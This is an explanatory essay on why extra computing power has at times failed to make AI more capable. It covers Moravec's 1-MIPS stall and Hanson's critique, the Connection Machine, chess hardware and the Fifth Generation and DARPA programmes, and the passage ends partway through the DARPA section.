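# When more computing power failed to make AI more capable, and why

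## What would it mean for more computing power to fail?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, following speech or proving theorems. Computers have become faster at a roughly exponential pace for as long as the field has existed, but AI systems have improved much less evenly. In the 1980s, companies and governments invested in special hardware for expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and the boom ended in disappointment. Programs for the board game Go stayed weak for decades, while chess programs improved enough to beat the world champion. Neural networks, the loosely brain-inspired programs behind today's leading systems, fell out of favour more than once before they worked well. Observers have described each of these as a time when more computing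 power failed to make AI more capable. But these events were quite different, and it is hard to explain a failure without first identifying what kind it was.

### Compute and the things it needs

Compute is short for computational resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for chips, software and data centres, and notes that it can also mean a count of calculations. The count is more useful for comparing one decade with another. It can be the number of operations a computer performs for a task, or the number it can perform per second. A machine rated at a billion operations per second still performs none while it sits idle. Engineers count modern AI work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the largest training runs have probably used more than 10^26 of them.

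Training compute is the computing power developers use to fit a model before anyone uses it. Inference compute is what the finished program uses when it answers, plays or reasons. A chess program of the 1960s did no learning, so all its compute was inference compute. Today's language models need a great deal of training compute, and they also need a great deal of inference compute because many of them write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

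Capability means what a system can do on a stated measure, such as a rating, an error rate or a benchmark score. Compute raises capability only when combined with other inputs, called complements, and the bottleneck is whichever complement is in shortest supply. Bengio and colleagues list algorithms and data alongside compute as the inputs that drive progress. The objective, the quantity a program is built to maximise or minimise, also belongs on the list. The economist Charles Jones calls such inputs "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

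Better algorithms can also make AI more capable without more compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier model GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of benchmarks. So a rise in capability doesn't prove that more compute caused it. Much of the current confidence in compute rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute. Researchers fit these formulas to past measurements, and the formulas may break down outside the range measured.

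### Four outcomes that people call failure

Sometimes the extra compute never reaches the program, because a promised machine arrives late or a laboratory buys chips and uses them for something else. This is easy to overlook because the public can see what a laboratory spends but not how it uses its chips. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies spend most of their compute budget on research and development, so doubling the chip budget is little evidence of how much compute went into training any particular model. Such cases provide no evidence about the returns on compute, because the program never ran with the extra compute.

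A second outcome is logarithmic returns, where each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability. Chess is the standard example. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) assembled a history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the compute was associated with about 242 more points of Elo, the rating scale that chess players use. A player with a 242-point lead can expect to take about 80% of the points in a match. For Go, the figure was 246. The chess programs' compute grew about 100-million-fold over the period, or eight tenfold increases. The last increase took ten million times as many additional operations as the first for the same gain of about 242 points.

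The gain in points per operation fell steeply, but the score still rose in a nearly straight line over the years because the supply of compute was growing exponentially. Thompson and colleagues conclude that progress will slow if hardware stops improving at that pace. An observer could easily think the method had reached its limit when only the supply of compute had changed.

On a plateau, more compute adds almost nothing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a plateau in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained language models on a fixed stock of 200 million tokens (words or fragments of words) and used as much compute as they liked, by enlarging the model and repeating the same text. They scored each model by its loss on text it had not seen, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. With the customary settings, making the model ten times as large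 lowered the loss by less than 0.1.

The models got worse past that point, which is the fourth outcome. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, did worse than one with 600 million, and too many passes over the text also raised the loss. The models were overfitting, which means they learned the peculiarities of their training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to other text.

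More inference compute can also reduce accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes purpose-built tasks on which models became less accurate the longer they reasoned. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks when models reasoned longer, so anyone relying on those benchmarks would have missed the decline. Longer reasoning also did little harm on tasks where larger models are known to do worse, so it helps to specify which kind of compute increased when saying that more compute hurt.

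### A formula for the missing ingredient

Economists have a compact way of writing down how two inputs combine. Let Y be the output, C the compute and X the other input, say data. Then

Y = (aC^r + (1 − a)X^r)^(1/r)

where a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on compute, and r sets how easily one input can stand in for the other. When r is negative the two are complements in a strong sense: with X fixed, no amount of C can push Y above a certain ceiling.

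If a = 0.5 and r = −1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2CX/(C + X). With X = 1, output is 1 when C is 1, about 1.82 when C is 10 and about 1.98 when C is 100, but it never reaches 2. Similarly, a job that spends half its time calculating and half waiting for data to arrive can at best run twice as fast, because even infinitely fast calculation wouldn't shorten the wait.

| Compute (C) | r = −1, X = 1 | r = −1, X = 10 | Cobb-Douglas, X = 1 |
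|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 10.00 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 18.18 | 10.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 19.80 | 31.62 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 20 | none |

Raising X from 1 to 10 lifts the ceiling from 2 to 20 and makes additional compute more useful. Going from C = 100 to C = 1,000 adds less than 0.02 to output when X is 1, but about 1.6 when X is 10. Compute can also be the limit. In the top row, where compute is stuck at 1, ten times as much X lifts output only to 1.82. A good algorithm can therefore show little benefit for years, until machines are fast enough.

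The last column shows the Cobb-Douglas form, which the formula approaches as r goes to zero. With a = 0.5, it becomes the square root of C times the square root of X. Returns diminish, since each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before, but there is no ceiling. Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies output by ten. When further gains require much more compute, someone might easily mistake that part of the curve for a plateau.

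Even the shape of the curve depends partly on the measure used. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which 242 points correspond to roughly fourfold better odds of winning. Chess results that look logarithmic in Elo would look like a Cobb-Douglas curve if one plotted the odds instead.

The height of the ceiling depends heavily on how negative r is. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula for the reverse question of how far unlimited AI researchers could speed up progress if compute stayed fixed. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 times the starting pace at r = −1, 4 times at −0.5, 32 times at −0.2 and 1,024 times at −0.1. When r is close to zero, the ceiling can therefore be too high to reach in practice.

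Nobody has a dependable value of r for AI. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily research compute and human labour can replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They report the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). Values below 1 mean the inputs are complements, and values above 1 mean they are substitutes. Their first model gave 2.58, which suggested that compute and labour readily replace each other. Their second model replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models. That estimate was indistinguishable from zero, which would make the inputs almost perfect complements. The data can hardly show which estimate is right, because there are only 27 observations and research compute was assumed to be always a third of training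 compute.

Forethought also cautions that economists usually estimate r from data in which the ratio of the two inputs varies by about a factor of two, while arguments about AI rely on extrapolating the result over many factors of ten. The formula is therefore best taken as an illustration of how a bottleneck works. Extra compute never lowers output in the formula, so the fourth outcome needs another explanation, such as overfitting or a badly chosen objective.

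### Three tests

A claim that compute failed, and that some particular thing was missing, breaks into three questions that evidence can answer separately.

1. Did compute rise? The relevant figure is the operations the program actually performed, in training or in use. Budgets, announcements and the speed of the best machine on the market are weak substitutes for it.
2. Did capability stay flat on a stated measure? "Flat" needs a threshold. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* counts a trend as flat when accuracy changes by less than 2%, and as merely noisy when the change is larger but the confidence intervals overlap. Historical records are rarely good enough for that, but a rating or an error rate still beats a general sense of disappointment.
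3. Did supplying the suspected complement release progress? The strongest evidence is that compute begins to pay again once the complement is there. A single jump in performance is weaker, because an improvement unrelated to compute would produce one as well.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues passes all three tests, so it is a useful model for judging messier cases. The researchers deliberately increased compute. With the customary settings, the loss stopped falling and then rose, and the best value they could reach was 3.75. The researchers then strengthened weight decay, a penalty that discourages overfitting by keeping a network's parameters small, to about thirty times its usual level in the larger models. With this change, bigger models always did better, along a curve approaching a loss of about 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered that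 estimated floor to 3.17, and using more text lowered it further.

So a better method and more data each allowed progress, and to some extent one could replace the other. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need about five times as much text to match their best one. They got that figure by extrapolating fitted curves to infinitely large models, but the real models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters each. Without extrapolating, they found that their best set of five models was still equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data.

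History rarely provides such a controlled comparison. Researchers in the 1980s did not hold the data fixed and vary the method, and new ideas often appeared in the same years as much faster machines. When methods and machines improve together, the third test can show that the combination worked, but not which of the two had been limiting progress.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument that more computing power does make AI more capable comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject, and by a large margin. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. In speech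 recognition, statistical methods that did far more calculation overtook systems based on phonemes and the human vocal tract, and methods that used more computation also won in computer vision.

In Sutton's explanation, the available compute looks more or less constant over the few years of a research project, so adding human knowledge seems to be the way to make a program better. This helps at first, but it tends to complicate the program in ways that make it less able to use later increases in compute, and progress eventually levels off. Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as compute grows.

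All of this is consistent with decades of stalled progress, and Sutton's own examples include some. Go followed the same pattern as chess, but took another twenty years. Search helped only once it was applied effectively, and programs also had to learn through self-play how to judge a position. In the passage on speech and games, Sutton credits the eventual success both to vastly more computation becoming available and to someone finding a way to use it well, and the two need not happen in the same decade. In terms of the formula, a program whose knowledge consists of what its programmers typed in has a fixed X, so faster machines can only bring it closer to its ceiling. They add little until someone invents a method that uses some of the compute to increase X, as a program does when it generates its own training games.

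Economists see something similar in factories. Forethought draws on Jones's suggestion that inputs look like strong complements in the short run, because people still use production methods designed for the old mix, and become easier to substitute once people invent methods for the new one. If AI works like this, the same history can look like a plateau over ten years and a bitter lesson over forty.

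People still disagree about where the missing input comes from. A 2026 essay at Econlib, an economics website, accepts that scaling works but argues that its efficiency depends on human insight into how to structure and steer the systems, so capital and labour remain complements. A defender of Sutton can reply that the lesson recommends looking for better general learning methods, and that AI may come to do more of the looking. Both views could be right about the past. Sutton's essay is little help in predicting timing, because it is compatible with a stall of any length. Its advice would have been sound for Go in 1990, but it would not have helped anyone predict that a program would take until 2016 to beat one of the world's best players.

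## Did AI programs before 1990 get more computing power?

Most AI programs before 1990 probably did not get more computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second. AI researchers seem to have used the improvement mainly to buy cheaper machines. Moravec was answering colleagues who took fifty years of slow progress as a sign that intelligent machines were centuries away. If his estimate is right, much of the evidence that faster computers did not help AI comes from programs that never ran on them.

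### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec goes through the period machine by machine. Most of the prices below come from the same paper, but the PDP-10's price comes from his chapter *Power and Presence* (1998).

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | That of a 1990s supercomputer | Somewhat under 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | Somewhat under 1 MIPS |
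| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

According to the chapter, American defence money gave AI researchers access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s. In the paper, however, they are using medium-sized machines by then, so the starting point is uncertain. Funding fell after the Vietnam War, and by the late 1980s the usual machine was a $10,000 workstation. The number of machines also grew, and Moravec writes in *The big freeze* (1998) that this dilution absorbed the gains in efficiency. The field as a whole therefore got more computing power, but it was spread over many more people, and individual programs got little of it.

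The numbers are only roughly consistent. Moravec says computer power doubled every two years until 1980 and every 18 months in the 1980s, which gives a rise of about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. From 1965 to 1988, the same rates give about 7,000-fold. Dividing that by the 1,000-fold fall in the price of the typical AI machine would make the later machine about seven times as fast. MIPS is also a crude unit, because an instruction may do more work on one design of computer than on another. Estimates like these can't rule out a rise of several-fold, but they are very hard to reconcile with a rise of 100,000-fold.

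The stall ended when the price of a researcher's computer stopped falling. Moravec's chapter lists personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997. His paper gives higher figures for AI programs, with 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. He links this growth to programs that could suddenly read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

Money was the main constraint, but some researchers also saw no need for more speed. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls finding in the early 1970s that a PDP-10 computer was far too slow for simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

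### Hanson's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer determined the rate of progress in AI. If it was the median researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse that. If it was the largest machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show what that machine was. Hanson believed that some researchers had used Connection Machines, a kind of parallel supercomputer, before 1990.

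Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of examples. The evidence that AI improves along with hardware came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, fields that many researchers had avoided because they seemed to need too much processing. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and they blamed slow progress on the huge amount of knowledge still to be encoded. If they were right, faster processors would not have helped them much.

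Moravec replied that AI never had the money for a serious supercomputer, even if it had pooled its hardware budget over decades. Taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the remaining 1% would have made each remaining machine 100 times as powerful. He estimated that this would have put those sites about seven years ahead, and he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. The seven-year figure is based on computing power doubling every year, as it did in the late 1990s. In the 1960s and 1970s it doubled every two years, so the lead would have been about thirteen years, and concentrating the machines would have been more worthwhile during the stall than Moravec's answer implies.

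Hanson also objected that a tenth of the money spread over a hundredth of the researchers still gives each of them ten times as much, so by Moravec's logic progress should have accelerated even after the cut. Moravec then conceded that "other bottlenecks would come to the fore" in an extreme case, such as a few researchers receiving 100 trillion operations per second overnight. He still thought computing power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of 1998.

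A few days later Moravec worked out a small model. He assumed that researchers and workstations each cost $100,000 a year, that a workstation starts at 100 MIPS, that the price of computing halves annually, and that the goal is a machine of 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with a workstation each reach that goal in year 20. If the funder dismisses half of them and spends the savings on hardware, the rest reach it in year 19. With 125 researchers it takes until year 17, and with ten, each using a $10 million supercomputer, until year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, since many contributions depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

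This makes researchers a complement to compute, which is a much weaker claim than that AI improves at the pace of its hardware. Hanson answered that the model needed a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers would produce with a given amount of computing. Neither of them had data for such a formula.

Moravec thought the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He said the unconscious part needed both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would help collect that knowledge faster, Moravec did not answer directly, though he agreed that bigger systems would take much more experimentation and data gathering.

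His own paper contains an example that fits Hanson's view. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry, but it had also learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Speech recognition improved when it had both more processing and more data, so its history alone can't show how much each contributed. For the fields that Hanson had in mind, the 1-MIPS stall doesn't settle whether more computing power would have helped, because researchers who believed that knowledge was their bottleneck had never been able to try a much faster machine.

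### The Connection Machine in AI laboratories

Some AI laboratories did own a machine that was much faster on paper. Thinking Machines Corporation built the Connection Machine CM-2 from up to 65,536 very simple processors. According to Moravec, a handful of AI centres, including the research institute SRI, received machines with 4,096 processors. During a sabbatical at the company in 1992, he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on one of these machines and never got more than about 40 MIPS. His Sparc-2 desktop workstation gave 20 MIPS, so two of those would have done as well and been easier to program.

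A lecture slide titled *The Connection Machine CM-2* gives the full machine's peak speed as 32 billion floating-point operations per second with special arithmetic chips installed. A machine with 4,096 processors is a sixteenth of that size, so its peak would be 2 billion. Moravec's figure of 40 million instructions per second is about 2% of that. The comparison is rough because instructions and floating-point operations are different units, and his machine may not have had the arithmetic chips.

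A computer reaches its peak speed when every processor always has something to work on. Thinking Machines' *Connection Machine Model CM-2 Technical Summary* (1987) describes a design that stores each item of data with its own processor and performs the same operation on all the items at once. This is very fast when each processor already holds the data it needs, but the calculation has to wait when data must come from another processor. *The Thinking Machines Corp. CM-2*, a technical description, explains that sixteen processors shared a chip and could exchange data directly, while the chips formed a network called a hypercube, with eight dimensions in the 4,096-processor model. Each of that model's 256 chips was therefore wired to only eight others, and a message could need up to eight steps to arrive.

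Moravec's program suffered badly from this because it used two separate grids of data and had to keep realigning them, which constantly moved large amounts of data. The manufacturer knew about the general problem. In a company report, *Communications Architecture in the Connection Machine System*, Craig Stanfill (1987) called communication the dominant problem in designing a machine with many processors.

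Some gap between peak and usable speed is normal. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute behind well-known AI systems, usually assumes that a program gets 33% of a graphics processor's peak speed and 17% of an ordinary processor's. A figure near 2% is much worse, but it comes from one program and from the recollection of someone arguing for a thesis. Moravec says that the CM-2 was very good at problems that fit neatly on a grid, so other AI programs might have got more from it. But he reports that other users had the same trouble and that the machines in AI laboratories were used very little. He also says that earlier attempts to build cheap special-purpose computers for vision took about five years to produce usable machines, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

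### Chess had the fast machines

Computer chess avoided the stall because it was good publicity. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored chess programs at some point. Some of the supercomputers were available only because their makers were testing them before shipping them to nuclear weapons laboratories. In the 1970s Ken Thompson at Bell Labs built Belle, a machine whose circuits were laid out like a chessboard and could find all the legal moves in a position at once. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, had 256 chips of this kind and examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Moravec rates Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS for chess. For other tasks, its speed was about 1,000 MIPS.

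In Moravec's chart, chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, a ten-million-fold increase would correspond to about 1,700 of the 1,900 points gained. Stored openings and endings and better scoring of positions also helped.

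Chess, the one well-documented field that kept getting faster machines, also kept improving. This supports Moravec, but researchers had identified chess early as limited by processing, so its success is weak evidence about how much the same machines would have helped programs that diagnosed diseases or understood stories. Moravec names oil exploration and intelligence gathering as further exceptions, but their results were mostly secret.

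### What the historical data show

Later estimates of the training compute of many early systems seem at first to contradict Moravec. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months between 1952 and 2010. At that rate, it would have grown about 120,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, almost exactly the growth that Moravec says AI missed. OpenAI's analysis also found that compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, with little trace of AI's booms and busts.

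But Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 systems for those 58 years, and a straight line through so few points can hide a long flat stretch. In their list of systems that set a new record for training compute, nothing comes between 1959 and NetTalk, a neural network of 1987 that learned to pronounce English text. A larger table from Epoch AI, a research group that maintains these data, has the same gap:

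| System | Date | Training compute (operations) | Time needed at 1 MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | March 1960 | 7.2 × 10^8 | 12 minutes |
| Neocognitron | April 1980 | 2.7 × 10^8 | 4.5 minutes |
| Back-propagation | October 1986 | 6.7 × 10^8 | 11 minutes |
| NetTalk | June 1987 | 2.8 × 10^10 | 8 hours |
| Zip code reader | December 1989 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 17 days |

The last column is a simple division that counts one operation as one instruction, which makes the older computers look better than they were. Epoch AI has estimates for ten other systems between the perceptron and NetTalk, and none of them used more training compute than the perceptron did in 1960. The fitted line rises steadily because it averages a steep climb in the 1950s, 27 flat years and another steep climb. The data therefore support Moravec for most of the period he describes, but they show the rise starting in 1987,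 a few years earlier than he says.

Longer runs explain much of that early rise. The zip code reader, a Bell Labs network that recognised handwritten digits, trained for three days on a Sun workstation, which works out at about 6 million operations per second. That speed is only six times Moravec's figure, but the run was 360 times as long as twelve minutes. A researcher with a personal workstation could leave a program running for days, which was hard to do on a computer shared by a whole laboratory. Moravec mentions running learning programs on a few dozen machines at once, for weeks, over holidays. Machine speed alone therefore understates the compute available to learning programs by the late 1980s. Longer runs don't help a robot, because it has to interpret camera images in time to avoid obstacles.

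The estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* allows for errors of up to thirtyfold in either direction for the least certain entries, and OpenAI aims only for the right order of magnitude before 2012. The 2,000-fold rise from the perceptron to the zip code reader is too large to be explained by a thirtyfold error in one of the two figures. The flat stretch is harder to interpret. Sevilla and colleagues included only systems that learn, and many early entries in Epoch AI's table have no compute estimate at all. Neural networks were out of fashion for much of the period, so training runs may have stayed small because few people wanted larger ones. Reasoning programs and most expert systems did no training, so these data can't test Moravec's claim about them.

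### Which cases remain

Many AI programs before 1990 did not get more computing power, so they are not cases where more power failed to help. Reasoning programs that ran on a PDP-10 in the 1970s and a VAX in the 1980s had about the same power throughout. Neural networks also had about the same power between 1960 and 1986, and when researchers did begin longer training runs, the networks learned to pronounce words and read digits. At least in Moravec's case, the CM-2 seems to have failed because most of its power never reached the program. Chess programs did get more power, and they improved.

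That leaves cases in which someone gave an AI program a faster machine and the program could use it. The obvious candidate is special hardware for expert systems. Another of Moravec's commentators, the Polish researcher Włodzisław Duch, objected that Japan's Fifth Generation project had emphasised how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform, and that not much had come of it. Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most people in AI believed, but did not discuss the project.

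## Why did faster machines not make expert systems more capable?

An expert system contains only the knowledge people have written into it. A faster computer can work through that knowledge sooner, but it can't add to it. This is much of the reason that the special hardware governments and companies bought for expert systems in the 1980s did little to make them more capable. Some of the machines also arrived too late to be of much use, though a few programs did benefit from the speed.

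### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

An expert system has three parts. The facts describe the case at hand, such as a patient's symptoms. The rules hold a specialist's knowledge in the form "if these things are true, then conclude this". The inference engine is a general program that matches the rules against the facts and adds any conclusions that follow. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, calls the separation of rules from engine a key aspect of the design. This separation let developers reuse an engine. For example, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, the developers of Mycin, a Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections, extracted its inference engine, called it Emycin, and could then load it with rules about other subjects.

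Suppose a mechanic writes four rules about cars that won't start:

1. If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, replace the battery.
3. If the battery is flat and less than a year old, test the alternator.
4. If the engine turns over and the fuel gauge reads empty, fill the tank.

A driver reports that the car's engine does not turn over, the headlights are dim and the battery is less than a year old. On the first pass only rule 1 applies, so the inference engine adds "the battery is flat" to the facts. On the second pass rule 3 also applies, so the inference engine adds "test the alternator". The third pass adds nothing new, so the program stops.

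Let F be the set of facts, and let T(F) be F together with the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all in F. The program computes T(F), then T(T(F)), and so on until the set stops growing. The four rules can add at most four statements, so the process must end, and the final set depends only on the rules and the starting facts. In 1983, expert systems ran 50 to 100 rules per second. At 100 rules per second, the two steps in the example take 20 milliseconds. A machine 1,000 times faster takes 20 microseconds and gives the same advice, to test the alternator. If the real fault is a loose cable, neither machine can find it, because no rule mentions cables. The mechanic could fix that by writing a fifth rule, even on the slow machine.

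Some real systems could delete facts or choose between competing rules, so the order of the steps affected the answer, but the program set that order regardless of the processor's speed. Speed does matter when there is a deadline, as there is for a moving vehicle, or when the rules can generate new statements without end. For example, the rule "if n is a number, then n + 1 is a number" can always produce another statement, so a faster machine produces more of them in the same time. Programs that prove mathematical theorems often work with rules of this kind. Once a program that diagnoses faults from a fixed list answers quickly enough to be useful, its rules limit what it can do.

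### Japan's inference machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The engineers, on loan from Japanese computer companies, worked at a central institute called ICOT. They were in effect building very large inference engines, based on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer answers questions by deduction.

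Japan's Fifth Generation project produced much faster machines, and programs were able to use the added speed. Speed was measured in logical inferences per second, with one inference corresponding roughly to one if-then statement. In July 1983 the magazine COMPUTE! (1983) put the limit for the big computers of the day at 100,000. It explained that a program has to search its whole library of rules for the ones that apply, and that the Japanese expected very large libraries. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, report that the hardware and software together reached 150 million inferences per second by the end of the project. That is 1,500 times the 1983 limit. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, confirms that the machines met their target of 100 million and credits parallelism, the use of many processors at once. In a number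 of cases, programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, much better than Moravec managed on the Connection Machine.

The applications were disappointing, and Feigenbaum and Shrobe found only demonstrations that nobody had deployed. The computer manufacturers lost interest, partly for this reason and partly because the project used only Prolog, a logic-programming language outside the mainstream. Edward Feigenbaum had little reason to play down what the Japanese had achieved, because he had been a leading American promoter of expert systems and had campaigned for public money in the early 1980s by warning that Japan would overtake the United States.

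ICOT invited foreign scientists to evaluate the project in 1992, and even the friendly reports support the same conclusion. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, congratulated ICOT on delivering nearly everything it had promised ten years earlier, but recommended that it improve its tools for representing knowledge through "feedback from sizable applications". Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, had hoped the project would prove logic programming superior beyond doubt, but concluded that it had shown only that the approach was practical. He blamed this partly on the short time left for applications once the hardware and software were ready, but more on the artificial setting, because he thought the people who need an application should develop it. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, was enthusiastic about the applications, but praised them largely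 for demonstrating the machine's parallel power.

One of these programs, Helic-II, was a legal reasoning system that predicted the possible judgments in a case from past cases and rules in the penal code. It ran faster on the parallel machines, but to extend it to simulate a debate between a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, the researchers needed descriptions of more cases and more rules. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, writes that this required the help of legal experts, and that the collaboration took more effort to set up than a similar one with biologists because lawyers and computer scientists had less in common.

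The project's theorem prover, MGTP, did much better. A theorem prover starts from a short list of axioms that contain all the knowledge it needs, then searches an enormous number of possible deductions. MGTP's speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. After further development, it settled open problems about quasigroups, which are algebraic structures whose multiplication tables contain every element exactly once in each row and column. The researchers also improved the program during those years, so the hardware was only partly responsible. Still, the project gave both programs plenty of compute, and the one that started with all the knowledge it needed produced new results.

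It is harder to say how far the project fell short of its own aims. Haridi and Sundström list three goals: knowledge-processing tools, highly parallel machines, and a programming language to link the two. The last two are matters of computer architecture, and ICOT achieved them. By the time they showed a 16-processor machine near Chicago in October 1989, the researchers acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they first expected. Their director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said the main goal was now parallel processing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut*. Bibel thinks the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the project's targets. He put the project's economic impact by 1992 at "probably close to zero", but considered this the wrong test for basic research.

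Nobody seems to have measured whether the applications became more capable as the machines became faster. Evaluators could check whether the project met its target for inferences per second, but that number does not measure how good the conclusions were. The evidence is therefore strong that 1,500 times the speed did not lead to useful expert systems within ten years, but it is weaker on whether the programs hit a true plateau.

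The special hardware also lost its lead quickly. ICOT's main programs ran only on its own machines, so it spent the two years after the project rewriting them for ordinary computers. By November 1993, the new software reached 2 million inferences per second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on one from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). In theory, 40 to 75 such workstations would have matched the parallel machines' 150 million. A MITI committee judged the results academically valuable but too far from market needs for companies to sell them within a few years.

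### Lisp machines

Most AI researchers wrote their programs in the language Lisp, and several companies, including Symbolics, Lisp Machine Incorporated and Texas Instruments, sold American buyers special workstations that ran it efficiently. Some of these machines also came with very good tools for writing and correcting programs, which may have helped a small team as much as the speed did. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had far more customers and improved faster than the Lisp machines.

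Expert-system software moved from Lisp machines to cheaper computers. Senator notes that Intellicorp, one of the best-known suppliers, converted its expert-system tool to run on personal computers, and that rule processing later became a feature of Oracle and other database systems. If speed had limited expert systems, the loss of the Lisp machines should have hurt them. The companies that made those machines failed because they lost to a cheaper competitor, so their failure is little evidence about the limits of the programs.

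### The vehicle and the speech recogniser

The United States responded to Japan with the Strategic Computing programme. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, announced it in October 1983 and expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. The money would pay for faster machines and for three applications that needed them: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved.

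DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) gave unusually specific estimates of the hardware. The table compares them with a machine that performs 40 million instructions per second, the top of the range DARPA gave for the most powerful conventional computers of the time.

| Task | Operations per second needed | Multiple of a 40-million machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speech in a cockpit, first demonstration | 40 million | 1 |
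| Natural language, 15,000 words | 1 billion | 25 |
| Expert systems for battle management | 10 billion | 250 |
| Speech, 10,000 words, any speaker | 20 billion | 500 |
| Vehicle vision at up to 60 km/h | 10 to 100 billion | 250 to 2,500 |
| Vehicle vision, long-range goal | 1 trillion | 25,000 |

The last figure comes with a mistake. DARPA wrote that speed would have to improve by a factor of a million, but it compared a trillion operations per second with machines that reached somewhat less than 100 million, which is a factor of a little over ten thousand.

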